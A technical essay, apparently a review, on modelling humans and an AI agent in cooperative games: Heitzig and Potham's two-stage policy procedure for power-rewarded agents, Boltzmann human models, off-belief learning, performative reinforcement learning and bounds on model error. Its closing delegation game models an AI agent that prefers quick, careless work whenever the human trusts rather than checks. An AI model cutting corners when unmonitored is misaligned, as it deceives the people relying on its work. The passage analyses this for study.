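2. At the desk, walking to the storeroom is worth 0.9 × 1.76 ≈ 1.59 and the desk task is worth 2.8. The human walks with probability 1 / (1 + e^1.21) ≈ 0.23.

The storeroom now has a single value, so the decision at the desk no longer depends on which equilibrium the pair would play there. In every such acyclic game, equations (1) to (3) have exactly one solution, because each state's values depend only on states that the program has already solved.

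Larger games require learning from simulated experience. Heitzig and Potham's first phase runs separately for each human and goal. The simulated human follows the current estimate of the Boltzmann policy, with some extra exploration that decreases over time, and the other humans act according to μ. A stand-in for the AI agent usually takes the permitted action currently estimated to be worst for the human, and occasionally tries another. After each step, the program moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The policy changes more slowly than the value estimates so that the estimates can keep up.

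The stand-in's behaviour changes during training, but it only carries out the minimum in equation (1) and doesn't pursue rewards of its own, so this is still a problem with one learner. Heitzig and Potham expect the phase to converge reliably because the version that stores values in a table is known to converge if the two learning speeds follow a suitable schedule. Their gridworld runs did not test that schedule, because they used a constant learning rate and reduced the human's extra exploration only to 10%.

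### What the humans expect of the AI agent

The worst case is only one possible assumption. Here are the results of four different ones in the lifting game, again without habits.

| Assumed AI agent | Value of Joint | Value of Solo | Human chooses Joint, β = 1 | Human chooses Joint, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Absent | 0 | 2 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Uniformly random | 2 | 2.5 | 38% | 18% |
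| Joint 80% of the time, as in the past | 3.2 | 2.2 | 73% | 95% |

(For the absent AI agent, a crate dropped with nobody else around counts as 0.)

The human stays below the AI agent's 20% threshold in both columns under the first two assumptions, and above it under the last. If the human expects random behaviour, which side of the threshold the human falls on depends on β.

The worst-case assumption encourages commitments and also gives a guarantee. If the human follows the computed policy and is right about the other humans, the cautious value is the least they can expect, whatever the AI agent does within its permitted actions. But the guarantee becomes less useful as the AI agent becomes more capable, because an agent that can defeat any plan makes all plans look equally bad. Suppose it could also lock the storeroom, which would make every payoff 0. Joint and Solo would then both have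 a worst case of 0, and the modelled human would choose between them at random, even if the AI agent had never locked a door. In the same way, a human meeting a single AI-driven car on the road would see no advantage in keeping right, since the car might swerve to either side.

A modeller with no information about the AI agent's policy might assume that it chooses uniformly at random among its actions. This is less extreme than assuming the worst case, and a single harmful option no longer makes all the human's actions look equally bad. Heitzig and Potham consider this assumption in an example with two unlabelled buttons, where the human wants one of two tasks done and doesn't know which button does what. Each button is worth 0 under the worst case and ½ under the uniform assumption, so the human presses one at random either way. In this example, the AI agent therefore has an incentive to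 commit to a meaning for each button under both assumptions.

The random assumption's weakness is that it depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If the AI agent can carry red or blue boxes and the modeller lists these as two actions, the agent's assumed probability of Joint falls from ½ to ⅓, which lowers the human's probability of Joint at β = 1 from 38% to 21%. Listing an action twice doesn't change the worst case.

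Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, computed the human's policy by "ignoring the presence" of the AI agent. This suits people with settled routines, and a modeller can check the computed policy against records from before the AI agent arrived. Their game used a grid of 25 cells, two of which held fruit. Each type of human assigned the two fruits values between −1 and 1 and moved as if alone on the grid, so the AI agent had to do all the avoiding. It had to help collect valuable fruit without getting in the human's way, with a penalty of 5 for entering the human's cell and 2 for standing next to it.

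In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the AI agent did not know the human's type at first. When it estimated the type from the human's moves and switched to a matching policy, its worst result over 441 types was much better than that of any fixed policy they tried. The two policies chosen as the best fixed policies stayed away from both fruits, even when the fruits were valuable. The simulated humans ignored the AI agent, just as the model assumed, so the results don't show how much the assumption would hurt performance with people who would notice a machine in their path. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their AI agent cannot affect the human's behaviour.

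They also prove a limit on the damage from acting on a slightly wrong human type. The part of the loss that comes from mispredicting the human's actions is at most

I · √(2d) · r_max / (1 − γ)²,

where d limits how far the real human policy diverges from the assumed one, I measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the human's actions affect what happens next, and r_max is the largest possible reward per step. This is reassuring when the human has little influence. In their own experiment, though, γ was 0.99, which makes the last factor 10,000 r_max, while the total reward can never exceed 100 r_max. The limit is informative only if I · √(2d) is below 0.01, so the human model would have to be almost perfect or the human almost irrelevant.

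If the human policy responds to the AI agent's past behaviour, as Heitzig and Potham allow in their 2026 revision, the state must include a record of that behaviour. Suppose the pair plays the lifting game repeatedly, and the human begins as if they had seen the AI agent choose Joint once and Solo once. If the AI agent then chooses Joint every round, the human's estimate of the probability that it will do so next rises from ½ to ⅔, ¾ and ⅘. If β = 1 and the human plans only for the current round, their own probability of choosing Joint rises from 38% to 58%, 68% and 73%.

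This human adapts, but the human policy can still be fixed before the AI agent's is computed. The rule that turns a record into a choice is set before stage two begins, and only the record depends on what the AI agent does. Tracking the record makes the state space larger. Over 100 rounds, a game with one state becomes a game with 5,050, one for each possible record at each round. The modeller also has to supply the rule, either from theory or from data on real people.

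The last of these four assumptions seems the most natural for people who work with the same machine for a long time. But it needs a starting belief, so the modeller still has to choose one of the other three for the first meeting.

### Level-k reasoning and off-belief learning

Game theorists have long used fixed beliefs to describe how people reason about one another. In level-k models, a level-0 player does something simple, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, random guesses from 0 to 100 average 50, so level 1 picks 33 and level 2 picks 22. Both are much closer to people's guesses than the equilibrium of 0.

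Every level has a definite answer, apart from ties, because it depends only on the level below. In the lifting game the answers never settle:

| Level | Human | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | random |
| 1 | Solo | Joint |
| 2 | Joint | Solo |
| 3 | Solo | Joint |

The two-stage procedure with a random AI agent in stage one amounts to a level-1 human and a level-2 AI agent, who both choose Solo and get 3. Adding one step of reasoning to each gives a level-2 human and a level-3 AI agent, who both choose Joint and get 4. Because the procedure puts the AI agent one level above the human, they always make the same choice, which is Solo if the human's level is odd and Joint if it is even.

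Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, except that each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. If the lower levels get equal weight, a level-2 human expects Joint from the AI agent with probability 0.75 and goes to the crate. A level-2 AI agent expects Joint from the human with probability 0.25, which is also high enough for it to choose Joint. Both choose Joint at level 2 and every level above it.

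Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, point out a weakness that both models share with stage one. A level-1 player assumes that its partner acted randomly in the past and will do so in the future, so it never accepts an immediate loss for a gain that depends on the partner acting sensibly afterwards. In their example game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, whose meaning the two have never agreed on, or lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also quit for 1 point, and Bob can quit for 0.5.

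Suppose Alice is the human and Bob the AI agent. Removing the barrier is worth about −4.8 to Alice if she expects Bob to act at random, and −15 if she expects him to act as badly as possible. A rational Alice quits in both cases, and the pair earns 1. If she had removed the barrier, any competent Bob would have looked at the pet and earned them 5. The second stage can't fix this, because Bob can only act well in situations that Alice's choices lead to.

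Off-belief learning avoids the problem by changing how players interpret past actions. At each step, they treat all earlier actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had produced them, but expect everyone to follow the new policy π₁ from then on. If π₀ is random, Bob infers nothing from the light, but Alice knows that he will use what he sees, so she removes the barrier. In ten independent training runs, agents trained this way earned 5 whether their partners came from the same run or a different one. Agents trained by ordinary joint learning earned 10 with about half of their partners and −10 with the rest, depending on whether they interpreted the light the same way.

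Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ is unique for a given π₀ in turn-based games of limited length if players choose by a Boltzmann policy with some randomness. Repeating the process, with π₁ as the new π₀, adds further levels. They tested four levels in the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25.

| Agent | With its own partner | With partners from other runs | With an imitation of human players |
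|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training (SAD) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first agent used a different network, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others', but the drop from 23.97 to 2.52 is far too large for that to matter much. Fixing beliefs made independently trained agents compatible, and here it did not end up lowering scores with their own partners, since the level-4 agents did best there too. The last column shows scores with a program trained on human games, which can't adapt as a person would.

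The uniqueness proof fails when players act simultaneously, since there is no past action to interpret. Hu and colleagues restore it by putting the actions in an artificial order and hiding the first action from the second player. They warn that the order may change the result, and it does in the lifting game. If the AI agent comes second, it assumes that the human chose at random, so it prefers Joint. The human expects this and also chooses Joint. If the human comes second, the same reasoning leads both to Solo. Heitzig and Potham's minimum also depends on an artificial order, in which the AI agent responds to an action it may not actually have seen.

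### One human, three solutions

Fixing beliefs about everyone else removes the need to reconcile different players' policies. It doesn't guarantee a unique answer if the game can return to an earlier state, because a human's choice now may depend on what the same human will do later. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two states and an AI agent that does nothing. In the first state, the human can stay and receive 1, or leave for the second state, where nothing ever happens again. With γₕ = 0.99, let p be the probability of staying. Staying is worth

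q = 1 + 0.99 · p · q, so q = 1 / (1 − 0.99p),

and leaving is worth 0. The Boltzmann policy therefore requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β / (1 − 0.99p))).

At β = 0.275, solving this directly gives three solutions, p ≈ 0.73, p ≈ 0.85 and p just under 1, in which staying is worth about 3.6, 6.3 and 100, respectively. In each solution, the human's expectation about their future behavior leads them to behave that way. In the first, the human expects to leave soon, so staying is worth little and they often leave. In the third, the human expects to stay for a very long time, which makes staying so valuable that they almost never leave.

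The appendix to the 2025 paper gives the three solutions as 0.52, 0.59 and 0.72, but these do not satisfy the equation. Staying is always worth at least 1, so at this β the probability can't be below 0.568. The range of β with three solutions is also wrong in the paper. It should be about 0.074–0.289, not 0.203–0.78. The paper's main point still holds, because there are three solutions.

The example gives a reward at every step, so it doesn't meet the definition of a goal, but the same thing can happen with a goal that does. Suppose each attempt to open a stiff lock succeeds 1% of the time, and after each failure the human can try again or give up for good. If the human hardly discounts the future, the value of trying is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99p). This is the earlier formula divided by 100, so the same three solutions appear at β = 27.5.

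The human's Boltzmann policy makes more than one solution possible. If the human is perfectly rational or has a fixed policy, a change in the estimated value of the future changes the value of the present by at most the same amount, and discounting then shrinks that change. Repeated calculation therefore leads to one set of values. With a Boltzmann policy, a higher value for staying also makes the human stay more often, which raises the value of the present further. At the middle solution, a small increase in the value of staying raises the value of the state by about 1.07 times as much, and discounting by 0.99 is too weak to offset this.

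Having more than one solution also affects learning. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a different two-state problem with two solutions and ran SARSA on it, a standard method that updates its estimates from the actions actually taken. With a Boltzmann policy and a constant learning rate, the estimates kept jumping between the neighbourhoods of the two solutions. Heitzig and Potham's slower schedule might prevent the jumping, but two runs could still settle on different solutions and so produce different human policies.

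One could instead follow a path of solutions from β = 0, as in the methods for choosing among equilibria. In the two-state example, the path starts at p = 0.5 and follows the pessimistic solution until that solution disappears at β ≈ 0.289. To continue, the program has to trace the middle solution back to β ≈ 0.074 and then follow the optimistic solution as β increases again. Heitzig and Potham suggest raising γₕ from 0 instead, but leave open whether this has the same problem. That path can also turn back, as it does at γₕ ≈ 0.98 when β = 0.3.

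Adding a clock to the state is simpler. If every state includes the time and the game ends at a fixed time, no state recurs and backward induction gives one answer. Setting the values at the end of the game then implicitly chooses the solution. In the two-state example at β = 0.275, a long game with final values of zero leads to the pessimistic solution. If ending in the first state brings a bonus of more than about 5.4, a long enough game leads to the optimistic one instead.

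Another remedy is to change how the human values a set of options. Equation (3) takes a plain average. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, studies the alternative

V(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β Q(s, a)),

which adds a bonus for having a choice. Two equally good actions together are worth ln 2 / β more than either alone. Together with the Boltzmann policy, this has exactly one solution for each β, even in games with cycles. The humans in Ghosh and colleagues' grid were of this kind. Pitis derives the formula from axioms about how an artificial agent should choose, so it isn't evidence that people value choice in this way. One axiom requires that the relative odds of two actions not depend on what else is available, and Pitis notes that this is unreasonable when actions are near-duplicates. In the storeroom, if the human can carry red or blue boxes, the cautious human's probability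 of Joint falls from 12% to 6%, although nothing of substance has changed.

Asadi and Littman propose a similar formula, mellowmax, which divides the sum by the number of actions before taking the logarithm. This removes the bonus for having more options and guarantees a single solution. In the two-state example, with the parameter set to 0.275 in both formulas, the human almost never leaves under Pitis's version but stays only 58% of the time under mellowmax with the policy that Asadi and Littman derive from it.

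## Second stage: computing the AI agent's policy

Once stage one has fixed the human policies, only the AI agent still has decisions to make. Its problem is usually an ordinary Markov decision process with a single best value. The problem is harder if the AI agent's reward depends on its own future behaviour, as it does in the work that introduced the procedure.

### From a game to a decision process

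Let p(g) be the probability that the AI agent gives to each goal g the human might have. The human's average policy is

π̄ₕ(aₕ | s) = Σ p(g) πₕ(aₕ | s, g), summed over the goals g.

Averaging over the human's actions then gives the transitions and rewards that the AI agent faces:

P̄(s′ | s, aᵣ) = Σ π̄ₕ(aₕ | s) P(s′ | s, aₕ, aᵣ)

R̄(s, aᵣ) = Σ π̄ₕ(aₕ | s) R(s, aₕ, aᵣ)

With several humans, the sums run over every combination of their actions. Three humans with five actions each give 125 combinations per state, which is tedious for a program but leaves no equilibrium to find. The best values satisfy

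V(s) = max over aᵣ of [ R̄(s, aᵣ) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, aᵣ) V(s′) ].

This equation has exactly one solution even if the game can return to an earlier state, because discounting shrinks errors just as it did for a perfectly rational human. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds of calculation reduce any initial error by more than 99%.

The AI agent may have more than one best policy. If the human chooses Joint exactly 20% of the time, Joint and Solo are both worth 2.4 to the AI agent. Ties more often come from interchangeable actions, such as carrying red or blue boxes. The AI agent loses nothing by breaking a tie either way, but the humans might if they care about something its objective leaves out.

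Learning also becomes simpler. In the earlier example of two learners who kept switching between Joint and Solo, each learner's switches made the other's estimates wrong. If the human's probability of choosing Joint is fixed at 0.12, the AI agent's estimates approach 2.24 for Joint and 2.64 for Solo, and they stay there no matter how often the agent changes its policy. Q-learning, the standard method for estimating such values from experience, converges to the right ones if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But these are the right values for the human model, and more training won't correct a mistake in that model.

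### Goals that the AI agent doesn't know

Using the average policy π̄ₕ means assuming that the human's goal is drawn afresh at every step. Heitzig and Potham let goals change at any time and weight them all equally because they want the AI agent to remain open to correction. If goals last, though, the agent ignores useful information.

Suppose the pair plays the lifting game ten times. With probability 0.3 the human always goes to the crate, and otherwise the human always carries boxes. Joint has an expected value of 2.6 per round and Solo 2.1, so an AI agent that uses only these averages chooses Joint every time, for an expected total of 26. An agent that remembers the first round knows what the human will do in the other nine. Its expected value is 2.6 in the first round and 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 in each later round, or 32.3 in total. If the human's goal were redrawn each round, memory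 would not help, and both agents would have an expected total of 26.

An agent that must infer the human's goals still faces a Markov decision process if the state includes its current beliefs about those goals. The agent updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each human action, while the human's policy, which maps goals to actions, stays as computed in the first stage. Including beliefs makes the problem much larger, since they can take infinitely many values.

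Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems a fixed policy can be arbitrarily worse than one computed for the human's true type. Their remedy is to adapt the agent's policy to an estimate of the type, without planning over beliefs. In one version, a program computes a best response to each of many human types before deployment. In the other, a neural network takes the estimated type as an input, so the agent doesn't need a separate policy for each type. Both are simpler than planning over beliefs, but the agent never chooses an action to learn about the human.

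In the fruit-gathering game, the estimates of how humans valued the fruits were sometimes far from the truth, usually because humans with different values moved in the same way. The AI agent could still predict those humans well, so it kept its advantage over the fixed policies.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate two reasons why a goal can stay hidden from someone who sees only the sequence of states. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may produce the same sequence of states. For example, two people may both go straight to a crate, though one wants it moved by noon and the other by evening, and no amount of watching would tell them apart. An AI agent could predict their next move without knowing their deadlines, but it would need to know them to decide whether to interrupt either person for an urgent job.

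Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest a middle way in which the AI agent starts with equal weights on all goals and updates them as it watches people. The speed of updating would determine how close the agent came to the assistance game, in which the agent tries to learn and serve a person's actual goal.

### Finishing the lifting game

In the lifting game, a cautious and perfectly rational human always chooses Solo, so the second stage gives the AI agent a policy of choosing Solo too, and both players get 3. The table also includes humans who follow a Boltzmann policy, under different assumptions about what they expect from the AI agent.

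| What the human expects | β | Human chooses Joint | Joint is worth | Solo is worth | AI agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | perfectly rational | 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 | Solo |
| Worst case | 1 | 12% | 2.24 | 2.64 | Solo |
| Random behaviour | 1 | 38% | 2.76 | 1.87 | Joint |
| Random behaviour | 3 | 18% | 2.36 | 2.45 | Solo |
| Joint 80% of the time | 1 | 73% | 3.46 | 0.81 | Joint |

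With a cautious human, the procedure selects the equilibrium that payoff dominance, risk dominance and the principal branch all rule out. The two-stage procedure is therefore itself a selection rule, and the assumption in stage one about what humans expect determines which equilibrium it selects.

The worst-case version of this rule ignores how good the best outcome is. Suppose moving the crate together were worth 400 instead of 4. A cautious, rational human would still compare a worst case of 0 with a worst case of 2 and carry boxes. The AI agent would do the same, and together they would get 397 less than they could. Human error helps here, because with β = 1 the human goes to the crate by mistake 12% of the time, and the AI agent waits there if success is worth more than e² ≈ 7.4.

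Experience wouldn't expose the problem either. When both carry boxes, the human behaves as the model predicted and would get 0 by going to the crate alone, so every shift in the storeroom would seem to confirm the human model.

### When the AI agent's reward depends on its own policy

So far, the AI agent's reward has depended only on states and actions. Heitzig and Potham's agent is rewarded for human power, and how much people can achieve depends partly on what the agent will do later. Their second stage has six equations, which continue the numbering of the three in the first:

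(4) Qᵣ(s, aᵣ) = γᵣ E[ Vᵣ(s′) ], averaged over the humans' goals, their actions and the next state

(5) πᵣ(aᵣ | s) ∝ (−Qᵣ(s, aᵣ))^(−βᵣ)

(6) Vₑ(s, g) = E[ U(s′, g) + γₕ Vₑ(s′, g) ], with the AI agent following πᵣ

(7) X(s) = Σ Vₑ(s, g)^ζ, summed over one human's possible goals

(8) Uᵣ(s) = −( Σ X(s)^(−ξ) )^η, summed over the humans

(9) Vᵣ(s) = Uᵣ(s) + Σ πᵣ(aᵣ | s) Qᵣ(s, aᵣ), summed over the AI agent's actions.

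Equation (6) gives the probability, discounted for delay, that a human pursuing goal g will reach it given what the AI agent actually does. The human instead acts on the value in equation (3), which is their own pessimistic estimate.

Equation (7) combines the goals into one number, X, whose logarithm is the human's power. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, the same as someone with a single certain outcome. The AI agent therefore has a reason to make people's options reliable.

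Equation (8) turns everyone's power into the AI agent's reward and favours those who have little. With ξ = 1, two people who each have two certain options contribute ½ each, so the sum is 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 however much the other gains. The exponent η, set slightly above 1, discourages the agent from trading power at one time for power at another.

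All the rewards and values are negative, so the minus sign in equation (5) makes the base positive. The agent is more likely to choose actions with values closer to zero. With βᵣ = 5, it is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose an action worth −1 as one worth −2.

The equations are circular because the policy depends on the values of actions, these depend on future rewards, the rewards depend on what humans can achieve, and that depends on the policy. This causes no problem if the game never returns to an earlier state. A program can then work backward, using the values it has already computed for later states to compute (4) to (9) in order, and get exactly one answer.

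### A reward that the AI agent takes as given

Heitzig and Potham (2026) class this kind of reward as an instance of performative reinforcement learning. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic introduced that framework in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use. They distinguish a stable policy, which is best when the environment it produces is treated as fixed, from an optimal policy, which is best when its effect on the environment is also counted.

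Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the learner chooses a with probability θ, then a gives a reward of ½ − εθ and b gives ½ + εθ, for some small ε > 0. Always choosing b is stable and gives an average reward of ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time raises the average to ½ + ε/8, but it isn't stable. At that point b gives a higher reward than a, so a learner that treated the rewards as fixed would go back to always choosing b.

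Equations (4) to (9) describe a softened version of a stable policy. In equation (5), the AI agent compares the futures its actions lead to, but leaves out its policy's effect on the power humans have already been credited with. Suppose a human, out of habit, asks for whichever of two tasks they want. The AI agent can then do either task, and the human is equally powerful afterwards. The two actions have the same value in equation (4), so the agent picks one at random and does the wrong task half the time. Counting only these two goals, the human's X before asking is 2 × (½)² = ½. It would be 2 if the agent always did as asked.

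How the AI agent breaks this tie changes the reward, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. A binding promise made before the request would solve the problem, because equation (4) includes the effect of an early promise on later power.

### Whether the second stage converges

If the game can return to earlier states, Heitzig and Potham can't guarantee that the equations have a unique solution. They also can't guarantee that a solution exists, because the equations break down when Qᵣ or X is zero, but adding a small constant to both fixes this. When βᵣ = 0, the AI agent acts at random regardless of the values, so the solution is unique. They conjecture that following this solution as βᵣ increases would select one solution for each βᵣ.

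They are less certain about learning. The update in stage two is not a contraction, since it doesn't always bring two sets of estimates closer together, so the argument for a unique value fails. They see some hope in the fact that acyclic games have a unique solution. That is weak evidence, because the human equations (1) to (3) also have one solution in every acyclic game but can have three in a game with cycles.

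The same thing can happen in stage two, even without the circular reward. Suppose the AI agent receives −0.1 per step in a good state, where it can stay or leave for good, and −1 per step forever after leaving. Keep these rewards fixed and use Heitzig and Potham's own values, βᵣ = 5 and γᵣ = 0.99. Equations (4), (5) and (9) then have three solutions:

| Probability of staying | Value of the good state |
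|---|---|
| 0.99999 | −10.1 |
| 0.997 | −31.8 |
| 0.52 | −98.1 |

As with the humans, the cause is a soft policy combined with a plain average, here in equation (9). Giving the game a fixed end and working backward from it leads to the first solution in this example.

Soft choice also helps with learning. If an agent favours the action that looks best, a tiny change in the estimates can make it switch actions abruptly, which changes what the humans can achieve and therefore the reward. Under equation (5), a small change in the estimates changes the policy only slightly. Heitzig and Potham chose this equation partly to limit how errors in the estimates spread.

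Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining, in which the learner finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it and starts again, converges to a stable policy if a penalty on concentrated behaviour is strong enough. In stage two the transitions don't respond to the AI agent's policy, because the human policies are fixed, so only the reward moves. The required penalty weight is then

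λ > 24 S^1.5 εᵣ / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and εᵣ limits how strongly the reward responds to changes in behaviour. For 100 states and γ = 0.99, λ must be more than 2.4 trillion times εᵣ. Unless the reward barely responds at all, a penalty that strong would swamp the objective. Even where retraining converges, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, it pursues a stable policy that may be suboptimal.

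*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) gives a newer, more encouraging result. At the start of each episode, the learner draws at random from the policies it has used so far. If each state has a simple learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that have done well, no single alternative policy does much better on average. After long training, this advantage is at most proportional to how much the transitions can vary with the policy. The reward may respond to the policy in any way, even abruptly. With fixed human policies the transitions don't vary, so the advantage should shrink to zero once the rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

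This is an advantage of computing the human policies first, and it would disappear if those policies changed with the AI agent's policy. But the guarantee applies to a random mixture of policies, some of which may be poor, and Heitzig and Potham used a different learning method.

### The gridworld experiment

In Heitzig and Potham's gridworld, the AI agent had to unlock a door for one simulated human without knowing which cell the human wanted to reach. It received no reward for the human reaching that cell.

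The program stored its estimates in tables and used a learning rate of 0.1 throughout. Both discount factors were 0.99, and the exponents were ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. In the first stage, the simulated human received extra reward for moving closer to its goal, which speeds up learning without changing the best policy. In the second stage, βᵣ rose to 5 during training, starting from 1 according to the main text and from 0.1 according to the supplement.

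The five runs differed only in their random seeds, and the AI agent cleared the way in all of them because doing so increases its reward. If opening the door raises the number of cells the human can reach with certainty from 10 to 20, Uᵣ rises from −0.079 to −0.037. The agent receives this higher reward at every later step, without needing to know which of the new cells the human wants.

The theory offers no guarantee for worlds like this one, where players can retrace their steps, so the five successes are mild evidence that learning can work without one. But a fairly unreliable method could also have produced them. If the true success rate were 55%, five successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Varying the seed also doesn't test whether the method works on other maps, and on this map opening the door was the obvious way to give the human more options.

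The experiment had only one human, so it couldn't test how the AI agent weighs one person's power against another's, or what happens when people have wrong beliefs about each other. Heitzig and Potham didn't report a comparison with an agent trained jointly with the human. The simulated human came from the same model that the AI agent planned with, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when the agent's model mispredicts human behavior, which is the error that matters most in practice.

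### What an inaccurate human model can cost

Suppose the AI agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and don't depend on its own policy. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Let ε be the largest such distance, in any state, between the real human policy and the modelled one. Three steps then give an upper bound on the loss from planning with the wrong model.

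1. From any step onward, the total discounted reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving a probability of ε from some human actions to others therefore changes its average by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. The same error can occur at every later step, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). The predicted value of any given AI policy is therefore wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ)².
3. The prediction may be too high by this amount for the policy that the AI agent computes, and too low by the same amount for the policy that is really best. The computed policy therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

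The second step is a case of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the damage. The usual proof lets a fresh share of probability go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. Keeping track of the share that is still correct improves the limit on the loss to

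2ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε) ].

| γ | ε | Highest possible total reward | Simple limit on the loss | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 200 | just over 100 |

At γ = 0.99, neither formula gives a useful guarantee for a model that puts just 1% of the probability on the wrong actions, so these limits are mainly useful for short tasks.

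Actual losses can be much smaller than the general limit, because an error in the human model lowers the AI agent's payoff only if it changes the agent's choice. In a single lifting game, if the model predicts a 12% chance that the human chooses Joint, the AI agent chooses Solo. Solo is still the best choice if the real chance is at most 20%. If the real chance is 25%, Solo earns 2.25 and Joint would have earned 2.5, a loss of 0.25. With an error of 0.13 and payoffs from 0 to 4, the general limit is 2 × 0.13 × 4 = 1.04.

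The third step compares two policies, so the human model has to be accurate under both, not only under the one the AI agent ends up using. Suppose the human has only worked with an AI agent that carries boxes, and has gone to the crate 1% of the time. A model fitted to records of that work predicts 2.97 for Solo and 2.02 for Joint, so the AI agent goes on carrying boxes. If the human would come to the crate 90% of the time once the agent started waiting there, Joint would be worth 3.8. The model's estimate of how often the human comes to the crate would then be 89 percentage points too low under Joint, the better policy. Records from the policy in use can't show this error, because the model fits them perfectly.

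*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma for models learned from data. Its error bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. The bound therefore loosens as the AI agent's policy changes, even if the model fits the data well.

If an AI agent is rewarded for human power, its human model must also cover goals that the agent has never observed anyone pursuing. For those goals, the agent has no record of behaviour to check the model against.

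## Choosing who leads and who follows

In the two-stage procedure, the AI agent responds to the human's policy, but the human doesn't anticipate that response. In a leader-follower model, the leader fixes a policy first, anticipating the follower's response, and the follower observes that policy and best responds to it. The leader's best policy and the follower's response form a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm can earn more by committing to its output before a competitor chooses.

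### Four ways to order a game

The human and the AI agent may now have different payoffs, Uₕ and Uᵣ. If both are perfectly rational, the four orders are:

| Order | Human's policy πₕ | AI agent's policy πᵣ |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | best response to πᵣ | best response to πₕ |
| Human leads | maximises Uₕ(πₕ, BRᵣ(πₕ)) | best response to πₕ |
| AI agent leads | best response to πᵣ | maximises Uᵣ(BRₕ(πᵣ), πᵣ) |
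| Two-stage procedure | best response to an assumed policy π̂ᵣ | best response to πₕ |

The two-stage procedure differs from human leadership only in how the human chooses a policy. A human who leads knows that changing πₕ will change what the AI agent does. In stage one, the assumed policy π̂ᵣ stays the same whatever the human chooses, so the human doesn't lead, even though their policy is computed first. Heitzig and Potham's cautious human, who expects the AI agent to react to each action, is closer to a leader. But the cautious human expects the most harmful reaction, while a leader expects the one that is best for the AI agent.

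In the lifting game, either player would lead with Joint, because the other would then come to the crate too and both would get 4. The two-stage procedure with a cautious, rational human gives them 3. Leadership therefore solves the coordination problem when the players share a payoff, but it favours the leader when they rank the equilibria differently. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives the example of two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they eat apart. Whoever can commit to a restaurant gets 2.

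### The delegation game

The differences are larger when interests conflict. Suppose a human gives the AI agent a task and then either trusts the result or checks it, while the agent works either carefully or quickly. Each cell lists the human's payoff first.

| | AI agent: careful | AI agent: quick |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: trust** | 4, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Human: check** | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |

Checking lowers the human's payoff by 1 if the work was careful and raises it by 2 if it was quick. The AI agent does best when the human trusts quick work and worst when the human checks it. No cell is an equilibrium. If the human trusts, the AI agent prefers to work quickly, and then the human prefers to check. The AI agent then prefers to work carefully, and the human prefers to trust again.

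Let p be the probability that the human trusts and q the probability that the AI agent works carefully.

- The human expects 4q from trusting and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q from checking. These are equal at q = 2/3.
- The AI agent expects 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from careful work and 4p from quick work. These are equal at p = 2/3.

In simultaneous play, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore p = q = 2/3, and each player gets 8/3 ≈ 2.67.

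If the human leads, the AI agent works carefully as long as p, the probability that the human trusts it, is at most 2/3. The human then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, so the best commitment is to trust two thirds of the time. This gives the human 3.67 and the AI agent 2.67. The human checks as often as in the Nash equilibrium, but the AI agent now always works carefully.

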